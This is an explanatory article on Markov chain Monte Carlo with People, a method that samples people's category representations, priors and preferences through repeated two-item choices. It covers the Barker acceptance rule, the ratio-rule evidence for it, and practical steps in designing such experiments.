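# Markov chain Monte Carlo with People: sampling beliefs and preferences through human choices

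## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Markov chain Monte Carlo with People (MCMCP) is an experimental method in psychology. It uses a long series of simple choices to draw samples from something a person holds only implicitly, such as an idea of what giraffes look like, a belief about what is likely, or a preference. Sanborn and Griffiths introduced it in 2007 in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*.

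One of the first experiments used the shapes of animals. A participant sees two stick figures of four-legged animals and presses a key to answer "Which animal is the giraffe?" The figure they pick, say the one with the longer neck, returns on the next trial beside a slightly altered copy of itself, perhaps with a shorter tail and a steeper neck. The participant chooses again, and the process repeats. The starting figure can be almost anything. After a few hundred choices, the chosen figures tend to look like giraffes, and they keep changing because many different figures make acceptable giraffes.

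The sequence of chosen figures is a chain, and each altered copy is a proposal. If the participant's choices follow a particular rule, in the long run each figure's share of the chain is about equal to the probability the participant assigns to a giraffe looking like that. The participant never has to state this probability.

### Why not simply ask?

The researcher wants to find a probability distribution over items, which assigns a probability to every possible item so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can list all these probabilities, because there are too many items. For example, nine parameters define the stick figures (neck length, head angle, foot spread and so on), and even ten settings for each would give a billion figures.

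The usual way around this is for the researcher to pick a manageable set of items and have people rate how typical each one is. That works well if the researcher already knows roughly where the category lies, but otherwise most of the rated items fall outside it. In *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) estimated how much of the space of stick figures each animal category filled. They drew the tightest convex boundary around each participant's samples for each animal and compared its volume with that of the whole space. Giraffes filled about 0.00004 of the space, and dogs only 0.00002. At that rate, a random figure has one chance in 25,000 of being a giraffe, and someone who rated a thousand random figures would most likely never see one. The estimate is rough, because a boundary around a limited number of points in nine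 dimensions tends to fall short of the true region. But even if it is a hundred times too small, a thousand random figures would include only about four giraffes.

Another familiar task is to show people one figure at a time and have them name the animal. This is an efficient way to find the border between two categories, but as Sanborn and colleagues point out, the answers do not reveal where either category has its centre. Suppose horses and giraffes are equally common, and their neck lengths, measured from the midpoint between the two categories, follow bell curves centred on −1 for horses and +1 for giraffes, each with variance 1. The odds that a figure with neck length x is a giraffe are then exp(2x). The odds stay the same if the centres move to −2 and +2 and the variances double. Two people with these different ideas of a giraffe could therefore give identical answers on every naming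 trial.

MCMCP avoids both difficulties. Each choice determines what the participant sees next, so the trials move towards the part of the space that contains the category and then mostly stay there. Because the participant has to choose which of two figures is the giraffe, the answers also provide information about which figures are better examples of the category.

### Sampling by proposing and accepting

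The method uses ideas from statistics that a simplified version of the giraffe problem can explain. Suppose there are only three stick figures, with a long, a medium and a short neck, and their probabilities as giraffes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one participant. Those three probabilities are the distribution. A sample is one figure drawn at random according to them, so a hundred samples would contain about 60 long necks, 30 medium and 10 short.

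Conversely, someone who has the hundred samples but not the three numbers can estimate the numbers by counting. With a billion possible animal figures, counting can't give the probability of any single one, but a few hundred good samples are enough to estimate the mean neck length, how much it varies, and whether long necks go with long legs. For most purposes, a set of samples can stand in for a distribution that nobody can write down.

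A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. In a simple board game, for example, a counter's next square depends on its current square and the dice, not on how it got there. If a chain can get from any state to any other, and does not cycle through them in a fixed rhythm, the share of time it spends in each state approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on where it started. These long-run shares are the chain's stationary distribution.

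Normally one has a chain and works out its stationary distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) goes the other way. The researcher starts with the distribution to be sampled, the target distribution, and builds a chain that has it as its stationary distribution. The standard recipe is to propose, then accept or reject:

1. Make a random variation of the current item. This is the proposal.
2. Accept the proposal with a probability that depends on how probable the two items are under the target. This is the acceptance step.
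3. If the proposal fails, keep the current item and count it once more.

The extra count in the last step matters because probable items get part of their larger share from being chosen repeatedly over proposed alternatives. Leaving out the repeats would understate that share.

Several formulas will do for the acceptance step. The one that matters for MCMCP is the Barker rule, which accepts the proposal with probability

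p(new) / (p(new) + p(current)).

In the toy case, let the proposal be one of the other two figures, picked by the toss of a coin. When the chain is at the short neck and the long neck comes up, the chance of acceptance is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. In the opposite direction it is 14%. Working through the arithmetic trial by trial gives the chance that the chain is at the long-necked figure:

| Trials so far | Chain that began at the short neck | Chain that began at the long neck |
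|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 43% | 76% |
| 2 | 54% | 67% |
| 3 | 57% | 63% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |

Both columns reach 60%, the target probability of the long neck. The first few trials depend on where the chain began, so researchers discard an early stretch of every chain, called the burn-in. The burn-in takes only a handful of trials with three figures, but hundreds when a chain moves by small steps through nine dimensions.

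Consecutive samples in MCMC resemble each other because each is either a variation of the last one or a repeat of it, so a thousand trials carry less information than a thousand independent draws would.

### Only the comparison matters

The Barker rule depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so replacing 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with 600, 300 and 100 leaves every acceptance probability the same. This is the main attraction of MCMC for physicists and statisticians, who can often easily compute a quantity proportional to a state's probability but cannot sum it over all states, which they would need to do to get the probability itself.

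In an experiment with people, the same property makes the task manageable for participants. A participant could hardly judge how probable one stick figure is among a billion, but can say which of two figures is the better giraffe. Sanborn and colleagues describe the method as suitable not only for probabilities but for anything that assigns each item a number of zero or more, such as its similarity to a remembered example. The chain then samples items in proportion to that number.

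Unlike in MCMC on a computer, where the researcher can calculate the relative probability of any two states and the only difficulty is drawing samples, in MCMCP the researcher cannot calculate it for even one pair. The distribution exists only in the participant's behavior. So the computer makes the proposals and the participant carries out the acceptance step, without knowing it or doing any arithmetic. The method depends on people choosing in roughly the Barker proportions. Psychologists have long used a model of choice with exactly this form, the ratio rule, and it fits many two-way choices well.

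### Three kinds of target

The question on the screen determines what the chain samples. Researchers have used the method to look for three different things.

A category distribution, p(x|c), gives the probability of each item x among members of category c. The giraffe experiment samples from a distribution of this kind. It is easy to confuse p(x|c) with p(c|x), the probability that a given item belongs to the category, but the two can differ greatly. A stick figure with an absurdly long neck is certainly not a horse, cat or dog, so if the only other option is a giraffe, p(giraffe|x) is close to 1. But hardly any giraffes look like that, so p(x|giraffe) is tiny and the chain should seldom visit that figure.

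A prior is the probability a person gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. To sample a prior, people see hypotheses on the screen and choose the more plausible one. For example, someone about to toss an unfamiliar coin might choose between the claims that it lands heads half the time and that it lands heads nine times in ten. Priors were part of the original motivation for the method. Sanborn and Griffiths observed that many models of human learning assume a prior, and that most applications infer it only indirectly, whereas samples would show it more or less directly.

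When people choose the item they like better, the chain produces a preference distribution. Liking is not itself a probability, so the two are related through utility, a number for how much a person values an item. Under the ratio rule, the chain visits items in proportion to exp(γ × utility), where γ, the choice sharpness, measures how consistently the person picks the item they value more. If one item's utility is one unit higher than another's, it turns up about 2.7 times as often when γ is 1 and about 20 times as often when γ is 3, even though the person values the items the same in both cases. A narrow preference distribution can therefore reflect strong preferences, consistent choices, or both.

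Judgments about categories, probabilities and preferences can differ for the same items. A person may settle on medium-sized red apples when asked which is the better example of an apple, but on small green ones when asked which looks nicer to eat. Sanborn and colleagues wrote that the method could also be used to study subjective probabilities and choice utilities, but all four of their own experiments were about categories.

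### Where the idea came from

The propose-and-accept scheme dates from *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues, 1953), which sought the average properties of a substance made of a few hundred interacting particles. In principle, this means averaging over every possible arrangement of the particles, with each arrangement weighted by exp(−E/kT), where E is its energy, T the temperature and k a physical constant. Placing the particles at random did not work when they were tightly packed, because nearly every random arrangement had a negligible weight. Rating random stick figures is wasteful for the same reason.

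They started from some arrangement of particles and nudged one particle at a time. They always accepted a nudge that lowered the energy. If a nudge raised the energy by ΔE, they accepted it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), and otherwise they put the particle back and counted the old arrangement again. They warned that most moves fail if the nudge is too large, and that the arrangement barely changes if it is too small. Anyone who designs proposals for human participants faces the same trade-off. Their trial run had 224 particles, and the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos took about three minutes to try moving each of them once.

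The Barker rule also came from physics, twelve years later, in *Monte Carlo Calculations of the Radial Distribution Functions for a Proton-Electron Plasma* (Barker, 1965), which simulated a hot gas of charged particles. The two rules differ most plainly when the current and proposed states are equally probable. The Metropolis rule then always accepts the move, while the Barker rule accepts it half the time. According to Robert and Casella (2008), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, the statistician W. K. Hastings published a general formula covering both rules in 1970, and three years later his student Peskun proved, for chains with discrete states, that the Metropolis form gives more precise averages in the long run. Mainstream statisticians took up MCMC in earnest only around 1990.

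On a computer, there is usually little reason to choose Barker's version. But a person choosing between two equally good giraffes has no reason to always take the newer one, and will probably pick each about half the time, as Barker's rule requires. Sanborn and Griffiths noticed that Barker's formula, which came from plasma physics, was the same as the psychologists' ratio rule, and they built the method on that match. They tested it on fish sizes that participants had just learned in the laboratory and on the animal shapes. Sanborn and colleagues published the full account in 2010. They added one experiment on the wording of the question and another on fruit, and worked out how a bias towards the old or the new item affects the samples.

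## Why a choice between two items can serve as the acceptance step

Barker's formula is useful here only if a chain that uses it converges to the target distribution and people choose roughly as the formula describes. The first condition follows from a short piece of algebra, but the evidence for the second is mixed.

### Equal traffic in both directions

Imagine a chain that has already reached its target, so that its chance of being at item x on any trial is p(x). Write q(y|x) for the probability that the computer proposes y when the current item is x, and a(y|x) for the probability that the participant accepts it. The chance that the next trial brings a move from x to y is then p(x) × q(y|x) × a(y|x). Detailed balance is the condition that, for every pair of items, this equals the chance of a move the other way:

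p(x) q(y|x) a(y|x) = p(y) q(x|y) a(x|y).

When detailed balance holds, each item gains from every other item exactly as much as it loses to it, so the shares stay the same from one trial to the next and the target is the stationary distribution. Detailed balance isn't strictly necessary, because the shares could also stay the same if probability flowed in a circle, from long necks to medium to short and back to long. But balance within each pair is much easier to check.

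Now suppose the proposals are symmetric, meaning that the computer proposes y from x as often as it proposes x from y. Call this shared probability q. With the Barker rule as the acceptance step, the left-hand side becomes

p(x) × q × p(y) / (p(x) + p(y)).

Swapping x and y leaves this expression as it was, so the right-hand side is the same and detailed balance holds.

The three giraffe figures give a numerical example of the balance. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a coin toss picks each proposal.

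| Move | Chance of acceptance | Chance of the move on any one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Long to medium | 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.100 |
| Medium to long | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.100 |
| Long to short | 0.1 / 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.043 |
| Short to long | 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.043 |
| Medium to short | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.038 |
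| Short to medium | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.038 |

In a thousand trials, the chain spends about 600 at the long neck and 300 at the medium neck. The computer offers the medium neck on 300 of the 600 long-neck trials, and the participant accepts it about 100 times. It offers the long neck on 150 of the 300 medium-neck trials, and the participant accepts it two thirds of the time, which is also about 100 times.

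The last column adds up to about 36%, the share of trials on which the chain changes figure. Under the Metropolis rule the share would be 50%, which is why a computer usually does better with that rule.

The symmetry of the proposals matters more in an experiment than on a computer. A program can correct for asymmetric proposals by multiplying in the ratio of the two proposal probabilities. A participant can't do that, and shouldn't have to know how the computer picks its proposals. Suppose each proposal changes a giraffe's neck length by one notch, and the computer proposes a longer neck twice as often as a shorter one. Each neck length would then appear twice as often as it should relative to the length one notch below it, and the samples would be biased towards longer necks than the participant associates with giraffes.

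### The ratio rule

Statisticians know the ratio rule for pairs as the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item i a positive strength s(i), and the probability that i beats j is s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)). Zermelo devised the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Luce's 1959 version, from psychology, covers choices among any number of options. His Choice Axiom holds that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If someone choosing among all three figures takes the long neck 60% of the time and the medium neck 30%, then after the short neck is removed they should take the long one 60/90, or two-thirds, of the time.

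The rule for pairs is equivalent to saying that odds multiply. In the example, the long neck beats the medium by 2 to 1 and the medium beats the short by 3 to 1, so the long neck must beat the short by 6 to 1, and it does (0.6 against 0.1). Hamilton and colleagues point out that this condition is Kolmogorov's criterion for a reversible Markov chain, which is a chain that satisfies detailed balance. The psychological assumption is therefore largely the same as the mathematical one. A single set of strengths can account for all of a person's choices if and only if their odds multiply, which rules out, for example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When such strengths exist and proposals are symmetric, the chain samples items in proportion to them.

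Hamilton and colleagues also compare MCMCP to pool in pubs where the winner stays on and plays the next challenger. If challengers come up at random and every match follows the Bradley-Terry model, each player is champion for a share of the time proportional to their strength. In MCMCP, the stick figures are the players, and the participant decides who wins.

### Three arguments for the rule

Three main arguments support the idea that people should choose in this way. They lead to the same formula but differ in their assumptions and in where they place the randomness.

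The original argument, from Sanborn and Griffiths, concerns a participant who believes that exactly one of the two figures is a giraffe. Either figure 1 is the giraffe and figure 2 came from somewhere else, or the reverse. Let g(x) be the alternative distribution, which is whatever the participant supposes about where the non-giraffe came from. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the odds that figure 1 is the giraffe as

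[p(x₁|c) × g(x₂)] / [p(x₂|c) × g(x₁)].

If g is flat, it gives both figures the same probability, and the g terms cancel. The probability that figure 1 is the giraffe is then p(x₁|c) / (p(x₁|c) + p(x₂|c)), and a participant who picks figure 1 with this probability is applying the Barker rule. Sanborn and colleagues extended the argument to the question of which figure is the better example. They measured representativeness by dividing an item's probability in the category by its average probability in the alternatives.

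They defended the flatness assumption by arguing that the two figures on any trial usually differ only slightly, so a smooth g gives them nearly equal probabilities. But the argument works only if g is roughly flat across the whole range of the category. The odds above are the ratio of p(x|c)/g(x) for one figure to its value for the other, so the chain samples in proportion to p(x|c)/g(x) however small its steps are. The error on each trial is tiny, but the errors consistently favour figures with lower g(x), so they add up.

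The harm will often be slight. If the category is a bell curve and g rises by about 10% per standard deviation, the mean of the samples ends up a tenth of a standard deviation too low. The harm would be far greater if participants took the other figure to be a horse. In the earlier example with bell curves for neck length, the ratio p(x|giraffe)/p(x|horse) was exp(2x), which grows without limit as necks get longer, so the chain would drift toward the longest neck the software can draw.

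*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) raises two further objections. The first is that the Bayesian argument makes sense only for categories. People asked which of two chords is more pleasant are not working out which one came from a class of pleasant chords. The second is that the argument assumes probability matching, which means giving each answer as often as one believes it to be correct. Someone who is 70% sure that figure 1 is the giraffe would be right most often by always picking it, so a good model of choice should explain why they would pick it only 70% of the time.

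A second argument starts from this better strategy. Let Λ be the log odds, log(p(y)/p(x)), where y is the proposal and x the current item. A participant who wants to be right as often as possible picks y whenever Λ is above zero. Sanborn and colleagues suppose that people do this imperfectly, with a threshold that varies around zero from trial to trial. If the threshold follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the chance of picking y is 1 / (1 + exp(−Λ)). Since exp(−Λ) is p(x)/p(y), this simplifies to p(y) / (p(y) + p(x)). The argument's weakness is that this formula is exact for only one amount of variation in the threshold, and nothing in the argument explains why people should have that amount.

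The third argument, which Harrison and colleagues prefer, puts the noise in the valuation. A participant forms an impression of each item equal to its true utility plus a random error, and always picks the item with the better impression. The errors may come from the senses or from unsteady judgment, and in a chain that passes between people they may also reflect differences in taste. If the errors are independent and follow the same extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, the chance of picking item 1 is

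1 / (1 + exp(−γ(u₁ − u₂))),

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities and 1/γ is the scale of the noise. If the utility of an item is the logarithm of its probability in the category and γ is 1, this is the Barker rule once more. The formula also works for pleasantness or any other quality that people can compare, and it doesn't require anyone to choose an option they think is worse.

One possible reason for the noise to follow a Gumbel distribution is that a sensation might reflect the strongest of many small signals, and the maximum of many random quantities often follows that distribution. Hamilton and colleagues trace this explanation to work by Thompson and Singh in 1967. If a sensation reflects the average of the signals instead, the noise is normal, and the result is Thurstone's older model of choice.

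The exact shape of the noise matters little for MCMCP, at least when proposals are close to the current item. With Thurstone's noise, suitably scaled, the choice probabilities stay within about one percentage point of the ratio rule. They differ mainly in very lopsided choices, which are rare between similar items. For small differences in utility, any smooth, symmetric noise gives a choice curve that is almost a straight line through one half, and the ratio rule gives the same line for some value of γ. The remaining error shrinks faster than the steps do, so it does not build up along the chain as the error from a sloping g does.

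### How the choice sharpness changes the samples

Probability matching corresponds to a choice sharpness γ of 1. To allow for other values, Sanborn and Griffiths raised both probabilities in the formula to the power γ:

a(y|x) = p(y)^γ / (p(y)^γ + p(x)^γ).

This is the Barker rule with p^γ in place of p, so the same proof of detailed balance applies and the stationary distribution is proportional to p^γ. For the three giraffe figures with γ = 2, squaring 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum of 0.46 gives shares of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

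| Choice sharpness γ | Long neck | Medium neck | Short neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a density proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). Raising the density to the power γ multiplies the exponent by γ, which gives another normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ/√γ. A participant with γ = 4 therefore produces samples half as spread out as their idea of the category. In the limit as γ goes to infinity, the participant always picks the item with the higher density, so the chain climbs until it stops at a peak, which may not be the highest.

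A researcher who sees only the chain usually doesn't know γ, but can still learn some features of the distribution. The peaks stay where they are, and more probable items still appear more often than less probable ones. The mean also stays the same if the distribution is symmetric around a single peak, but in a skewed distribution it moves towards the peak as γ rises.

The samples don't preserve ratios. If a person thinks red apples are three times as typical as green ones, and the two peaks have the same shape, the samples contain nine times as many red apples as green ones when γ is 2. The samples don't preserve the overall spread either, because it depends on both how broad a person's idea of giraffes is and how consistently they choose, just as it does for preferences.

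Sanborn and colleagues also say that raising distributions to a power preserves the ranking of features by variance, which is true for normal distributions but not in general. Suppose neck length has a normal distribution with variance 1, and tail length has a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked and has heavier tails, with variance 1.5. Raising both to the power 2 halves the first variance and quarters the second, leaving 0.5 and about 0.38, so neck length now has the larger variance.

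This also assumes that γ is the same for all figures. If a participant chooses more sharply among familiar-looking figures than among odd ones, no single power of p describes the resulting distribution.

### Do people choose this way?

The evidence bears on two separate claims. The first is that choices between two items follow the ratio rule for some value of γ, which the method requires at least approximately. The second is that γ is 1, which matters only to researchers who want to take the spread and the ratios at face value.

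Sanborn and Griffiths supported the form of the ratio rule by citing studies from the 1950s in which it fitted choices between pairs well. Wills, Reimers and colleagues (2000), in *Tests of the ratio rule in categorization*, found this support thin. Participants in such studies compared every pair in a small set of items, for example choosing the sweeter of two flavors. One typical test had four items, so the rule had four strengths with which to fit only six choice proportions, and almost any reasonable formula might have fitted them. The samples were also small, and no one had tested a rival formula on the same data. Researchers who later compared the ratio rule with Thurstone's model disagreed. Burke and Zinnes (1965) favored Thurstone's model based on three experiments, while Hohle (1966) favored the ratio rule based on others. This disagreement is unsurprising and matters little for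 MCMCP, because the two models differ so little for pairs.

The ratio rule does worse with three or more options, although an early study looked encouraging. In 1957, Clarke asked listeners to identify syllables in noise from a list of six, and used the rule to predict from their answers what they would do with a list of three. About 95% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the observed proportions, but Clarke, too, tested no alternative to the rule.

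Wills and colleagues tested a prediction of the ratio rule that could fail more clearly. They taught people three categories, A, B and C, of patterns made up of 12 symbols. Every test pattern had four symbols typical of A, and the other eight were divided between B and C in varying proportions. Some participants could answer A, B or C, while others could answer only B or C. Under the ratio rule, two quantities depend on the strength of A relative to B and C combined: the chance of answering A, and the proportion by which the chance of answering B rises when A is not an option. The two must therefore rise and fall together as the mix of B and C symbols changes.

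A first experiment with 24 participants was inconclusive. In the second, with 36, the chance of answering A was highest for mixed patterns and fell towards the extremes, while the other quantity followed a curve that bent the opposite way. The test assumes that a category's strength depends only on how many of its symbols the pattern contains. Participants were also choosing a label for one item, whereas in MCMCP they choose between two items. Still, Sanborn and colleagues cite this study and two others in accepting that the rule does not seem to extend to larger sets of options.

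That is a problem for anyone who wants to show participants three or more items at a time, but it needn't be one for the two-item version. Yellott proved in 1977 that with three or more options, Thurstone-style noise of equal spread gives the ratio rule only if it has the Gumbel shape, so the results of Wills and colleagues count against Gumbel noise. With two options, other kinds of noise also give the rule, even though they can fail to give it for larger sets. For example, the impression each figure makes could be a random draw from an exponential distribution whose mean is the figure's strength, with the participant picking the larger draw. This gives the ratio rule exactly for pairs, but in a three-way choice among the giraffe figures, the long neck would win 63% of the time instead of the 60% given by the rule.

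There is more evidence on probability matching, but it is more contradictory. Much of it comes from learning experiments in which people repeatedly guess which of two outcomes will come next. If one outcome occurs on 70% of trials, always choosing that outcome gives 70% correct guesses, while matching gives only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found strong evidence of matching even when participants played for real money, though the tendency varied between people and with the payoffs. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* reaches the opposite conclusion for humans and other primates. It also describes over-matching, in which people choose the better option more than 70% of the time but not always. In MCMCP, this corresponds to a γ above 1. With γ = 2, a person would choose the better option about 84% of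 the time.

These experiments may not apply well to MCMCP in any case. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes the behavior mostly to people trying out options and being influenced by recent outcomes. An MCMCP participant choosing giraffes gets no reward and never learns whether a choice was correct, so they have little reason to explore and little feedback to react to.

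Studies of perception are closer to the task, because participants judge what is in front of them. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* (Wozny, Beierholm and Shams, 2010), participants saw a flash and heard a burst of noise, sometimes from the same place, and pointed to where each came from. To place the sound well, a person has to judge whether it shares a source with the flash. The researchers compared three strategies for each participant: going with the more probable answer to that question, averaging over both answers, or picking an answer at random in proportion to its probability. The third strategy fitted best for 82 of the 110 people whose data clearly favored one strategy, and for 64% of all 146 participants. This is good evidence for something like matching, although the matching is in a hidden step of the judgment, not in the response itself.

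By contrast, Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, found evidence against probability matching in a different task. Their participants saw a faint black spot and a faint white spot in visual noise, one after the other, and reported the order. The experimenters secretly repeated some trials exactly. A person who matches probabilities answers at random when both orders seem equally likely, and so will often contradict an earlier answer to the same trial. Three practised observers, who did almost 10,000 trials each, were more consistent on difficult trials than matching allows.

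Murray and colleagues also compared the efficiency found in earlier results with the highest efficiency a matching observer could achieve. Efficiency is the squared ratio of an observer's sensitivity to that of an ideal observer. In a task where people were right 69% of the time, their efficiency was 83%, while a matching observer could reach at most 44%. For detecting symmetry, at 60% correct, the figures were 50% and 26%.

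This seriously weakens the Bayesian argument for the ratio rule, at least for experts, because that argument needs people to pick at random according to their beliefs. It does not weaken the argument from noisy utilities. The model that Murray and colleagues favor, in which an observer has a noisy impression and then always picks the more probable answer, has the same structure, with normal noise in place of Gumbel noise. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* also supports a flexible γ. Its simulations added noise to a person's beliefs, or replaced the beliefs with a limited number of samples from them, and in both cases a power of the original probabilities described the resulting choices well.

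So it seems reasonable to rely on the general form of the rule for pairs, but not on γ being 1. Murray and colleagues did not rule out matching in 21 unpractised observers once they allowed for extra noise. They suggest that matching is more likely when people see the items clearly and the difficulty lies in what the items mean. Choosing the better of two stick-figure giraffes is such a task. But MCMCP participants make hundreds or thousands of choices, and in one learning experiment that Murray and colleagues cite, matching declined over 1,800 trials until fewer than half of the participants still did it. If γ also rises with practice in MCMCP, the later part of a chain will be narrower than the earlier part, even though the participant's idea of a giraffe hasn't changed.

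## Setting up the experiment

The participant supplies only the acceptance step, so the researcher has to decide everything else. The six decisions below are in roughly the order they come up.

### Step 1: Choose a space of items

The simplest spaces have parameters that the researcher defines by hand, like the nine for the stick figures. The fruits in Sanborn and colleagues' last experiment had six: three for color and three that set the shape through the size and spacing of three overlapping circles. Hand-made parameters are easy to interpret. For example, neck length is one of the numbers in each sample. But a chain can only produce items that the parameters can express.

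The range of each parameter should be wide. The stick figures came from an earlier study that used narrow ranges, and in pilot runs the chains often clustered at the edges. Sanborn and colleagues widened the ranges to make the space about 3,800 times larger, which is equivalent to making each of the nine ranges about two and a half times as wide. Only 0.4% of the final samples fell within the old limits.

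Photographs are hard to vary by hand, but a neural network can learn to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the experimenter can use those numbers as the parameters. In *PriorProbe*, Yan, Chater and Sanborn (2026) built a space of facial expressions this way. Their network described an expression with 128 numbers, which they judged too many for a chain to explore efficiently, so they trained a second network to compress them to 16. Because extra dimensions slow a chain, the slider method of Harrison and colleagues may be a better choice for a space with many of them.

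The third option is a fixed set of items, such as photographs, words or products. There are no parameters here, so it isn't obvious what a slight variation of an item would be. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying representations of categories of discrete items using Markov chain Monte Carlo*, solved this by making every item a point in a network of similar items:

1. Compute a rough similarity score for every pair of items.
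2. Link the items so that each has the same number of neighbors, b, and the linked pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. On most trials, propose a random neighbor of the current item. On the rest (10% in their experiments), propose any item in the set, so that the chain can reach distant groups.

Linking each item to the b items most similar to it would be easier, but the proposals would no longer be symmetric. An unusual photograph's closest match may be an ordinary one that has at least b closer matches of its own, so the computer would propose the ordinary photograph from the unusual one but never the reverse. Making every link run both ways doesn't restore the symmetry, because ordinary photographs then have more neighbors. From a photograph with 12 neighbors, the computer proposes each of them one time in 12, but from a neighbor with six, it proposes the first photograph one time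 in six. Under the Barker rule, the chain then samples each item in proportion to its probability multiplied by its number of neighbors, so the photograph with 12 neighbors appears twice as often as an equally probable one with six.

Finding the best set of links exactly takes too long when there are many items, so Hsu and colleagues used an approximate algorithm that leaves small differences in the number of neighbors. The similarity scores can be crude, because poor scores slow the chain down but don't change what it converges to, as long as the chain can get from any item to any other.

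*Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo with people* (Hsu, Martin and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on three sets of stimuli. The first contained 1,271 photographs of faces, and participants chose the happier or the sadder of two. Forty other people then rated averages of the chosen faces on a scale from 1 (very sad) to 9 (very happy). The happy averages scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher than those from an earlier MCMCP study that used a parameterized space built from the same photographs. For sad faces, the two methods did about equally well. But the happiest face is not necessarily the most typical happy face, so high ratings don't show that the chain sampled the category accurately.

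The second set was 160 words, 32 for each of the five "moral foundations" in a theory from social psychology. According to the theory, liberals care mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and purity. Participants repeatedly chose the word more relevant to morality, and the words they chose divided up as follows:

| Foundation | 52 conservatives | 131 liberals |
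|---|---|---|
| Harm | 15% | 27% |
| Fairness | 19% | 29% |
| Loyalty | 10% | 10% |
| Authority | 15% | 13% |
| Purity | 41% | 21% |

Hsu and colleagues consider these results consistent with the theory. They seem to support it only partly, because conservatives gave much more weight to purity but hardly any more to loyalty or authority.

The third set was 4,000 images of the seasons from the internet. These form almost eight million pairs, far too many for people to compare. Chains of 1,000 trials still settled on recognizably different images and colors for each season, but they were too short to visit most of the images, so they couldn't be used to estimate the probability of each one.

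A fixed set also introduces biases. If a quarter of the winter pictures show ski slopes, skiing will take up a large share of the samples even if people don't favor those pictures over the others. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a set with mostly young women and old men, where comparing male and female faces could end up comparing ages.

### Step 2: Word the question

Sanborn and colleagues considered three wordings for categories.

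The simplest question to ask participants is "Which belongs to the category?" It works well when one item clearly belongs and the other doesn't, but participants can find it confusing when both belong or neither does. If the category is giraffes, for example, neither figure may pass for a giraffe at the start, and both usually will once the chain has settled.

Asking "Which is a better example?" makes sense for any pair of items, but people may favor items that are easy to tell apart from other categories, which biases the samples towards exaggerated features.

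"Which is more likely to have come from the category?" is the most direct way to ask about p(x|c). It sounds natural when the items have a source, such as a fish farm, but rather odd when they don't, as with giraffes.

In one experiment, 12 people answered each of three wordings of the question after learning what fish from a fish farm look like. For all three, the average and spread of the samples were close to those of the fish that participants had learned from. However, the groups were too small to rule out modest differences, and the fish varied only in height. For everyday categories, "better example" is probably the safest default. The wording should stay the same throughout a chain, because changing the question can change the target.

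The rest of the instructions matter too. A round red shape could be an apple or a grape depending on its size, so in the fruit experiment Sanborn and colleagues drew each fruit on a plate and kept a ruler on the screen to show that the plate was ten inches across. In pilot sessions for *Charting children's fruit categories with Markov-Chain Monte Carlo with People* (León-Villagrá, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023), several children enjoyed picking silly answers such as blue oranges. The researchers introduced a robot that wanted to learn to draw fruit, which discouraged this.

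### Step 3: Choose the proposals

In the stick-figure experiment, each proposal changed all nine parameters at once. The computer drew each new value from a normal distribution centered on the current value, with a standard deviation of 7% of that parameter's range. Sanborn and colleagues chose 7% through informal piloting, aiming for participants to accept between 20% and 40% of proposals. They took that target from statistical work on sampling normal distributions.

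Steps that are too small make the chain slow, because the distance a random walk covers grows only with the square root of the number of moves. If nothing pulls the chain in either direction, crossing 70% of a parameter's range in steps of 7% takes about 100 accepted moves, or 400 trials if participants accept a quarter of the proposals. Halving the step size raises the number of accepted moves to about 400.

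Steps that are too large waste trials on bad proposals, especially when many parameters change together. For example, if each of nine changes has an independent 80% chance of leaving a passable giraffe, only 13% of proposals will be passable.

As the steps shrink, the two items become hard to tell apart and the acceptance rate approaches 50%. A rate close to 50% suggests that the steps are too small or that the participant is clicking at random.

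Some categories have separate peaks. A chain that has settled on red apples may never reach green ones by small steps, because the colors in between are poor examples of apples. For the fruits, Sanborn and colleagues used the 7% steps on 80% of trials. On another 10%, the computer picked a new shape and kept the color, and on the last 10% it picked a new color and kept the shape. People perceive shape and color separately, and a good apple shape with a new color is much more likely to be chosen than a new shape and color together. This mixture is still symmetric, because each kind of proposal is symmetric and the proportions don't depend on the current item.

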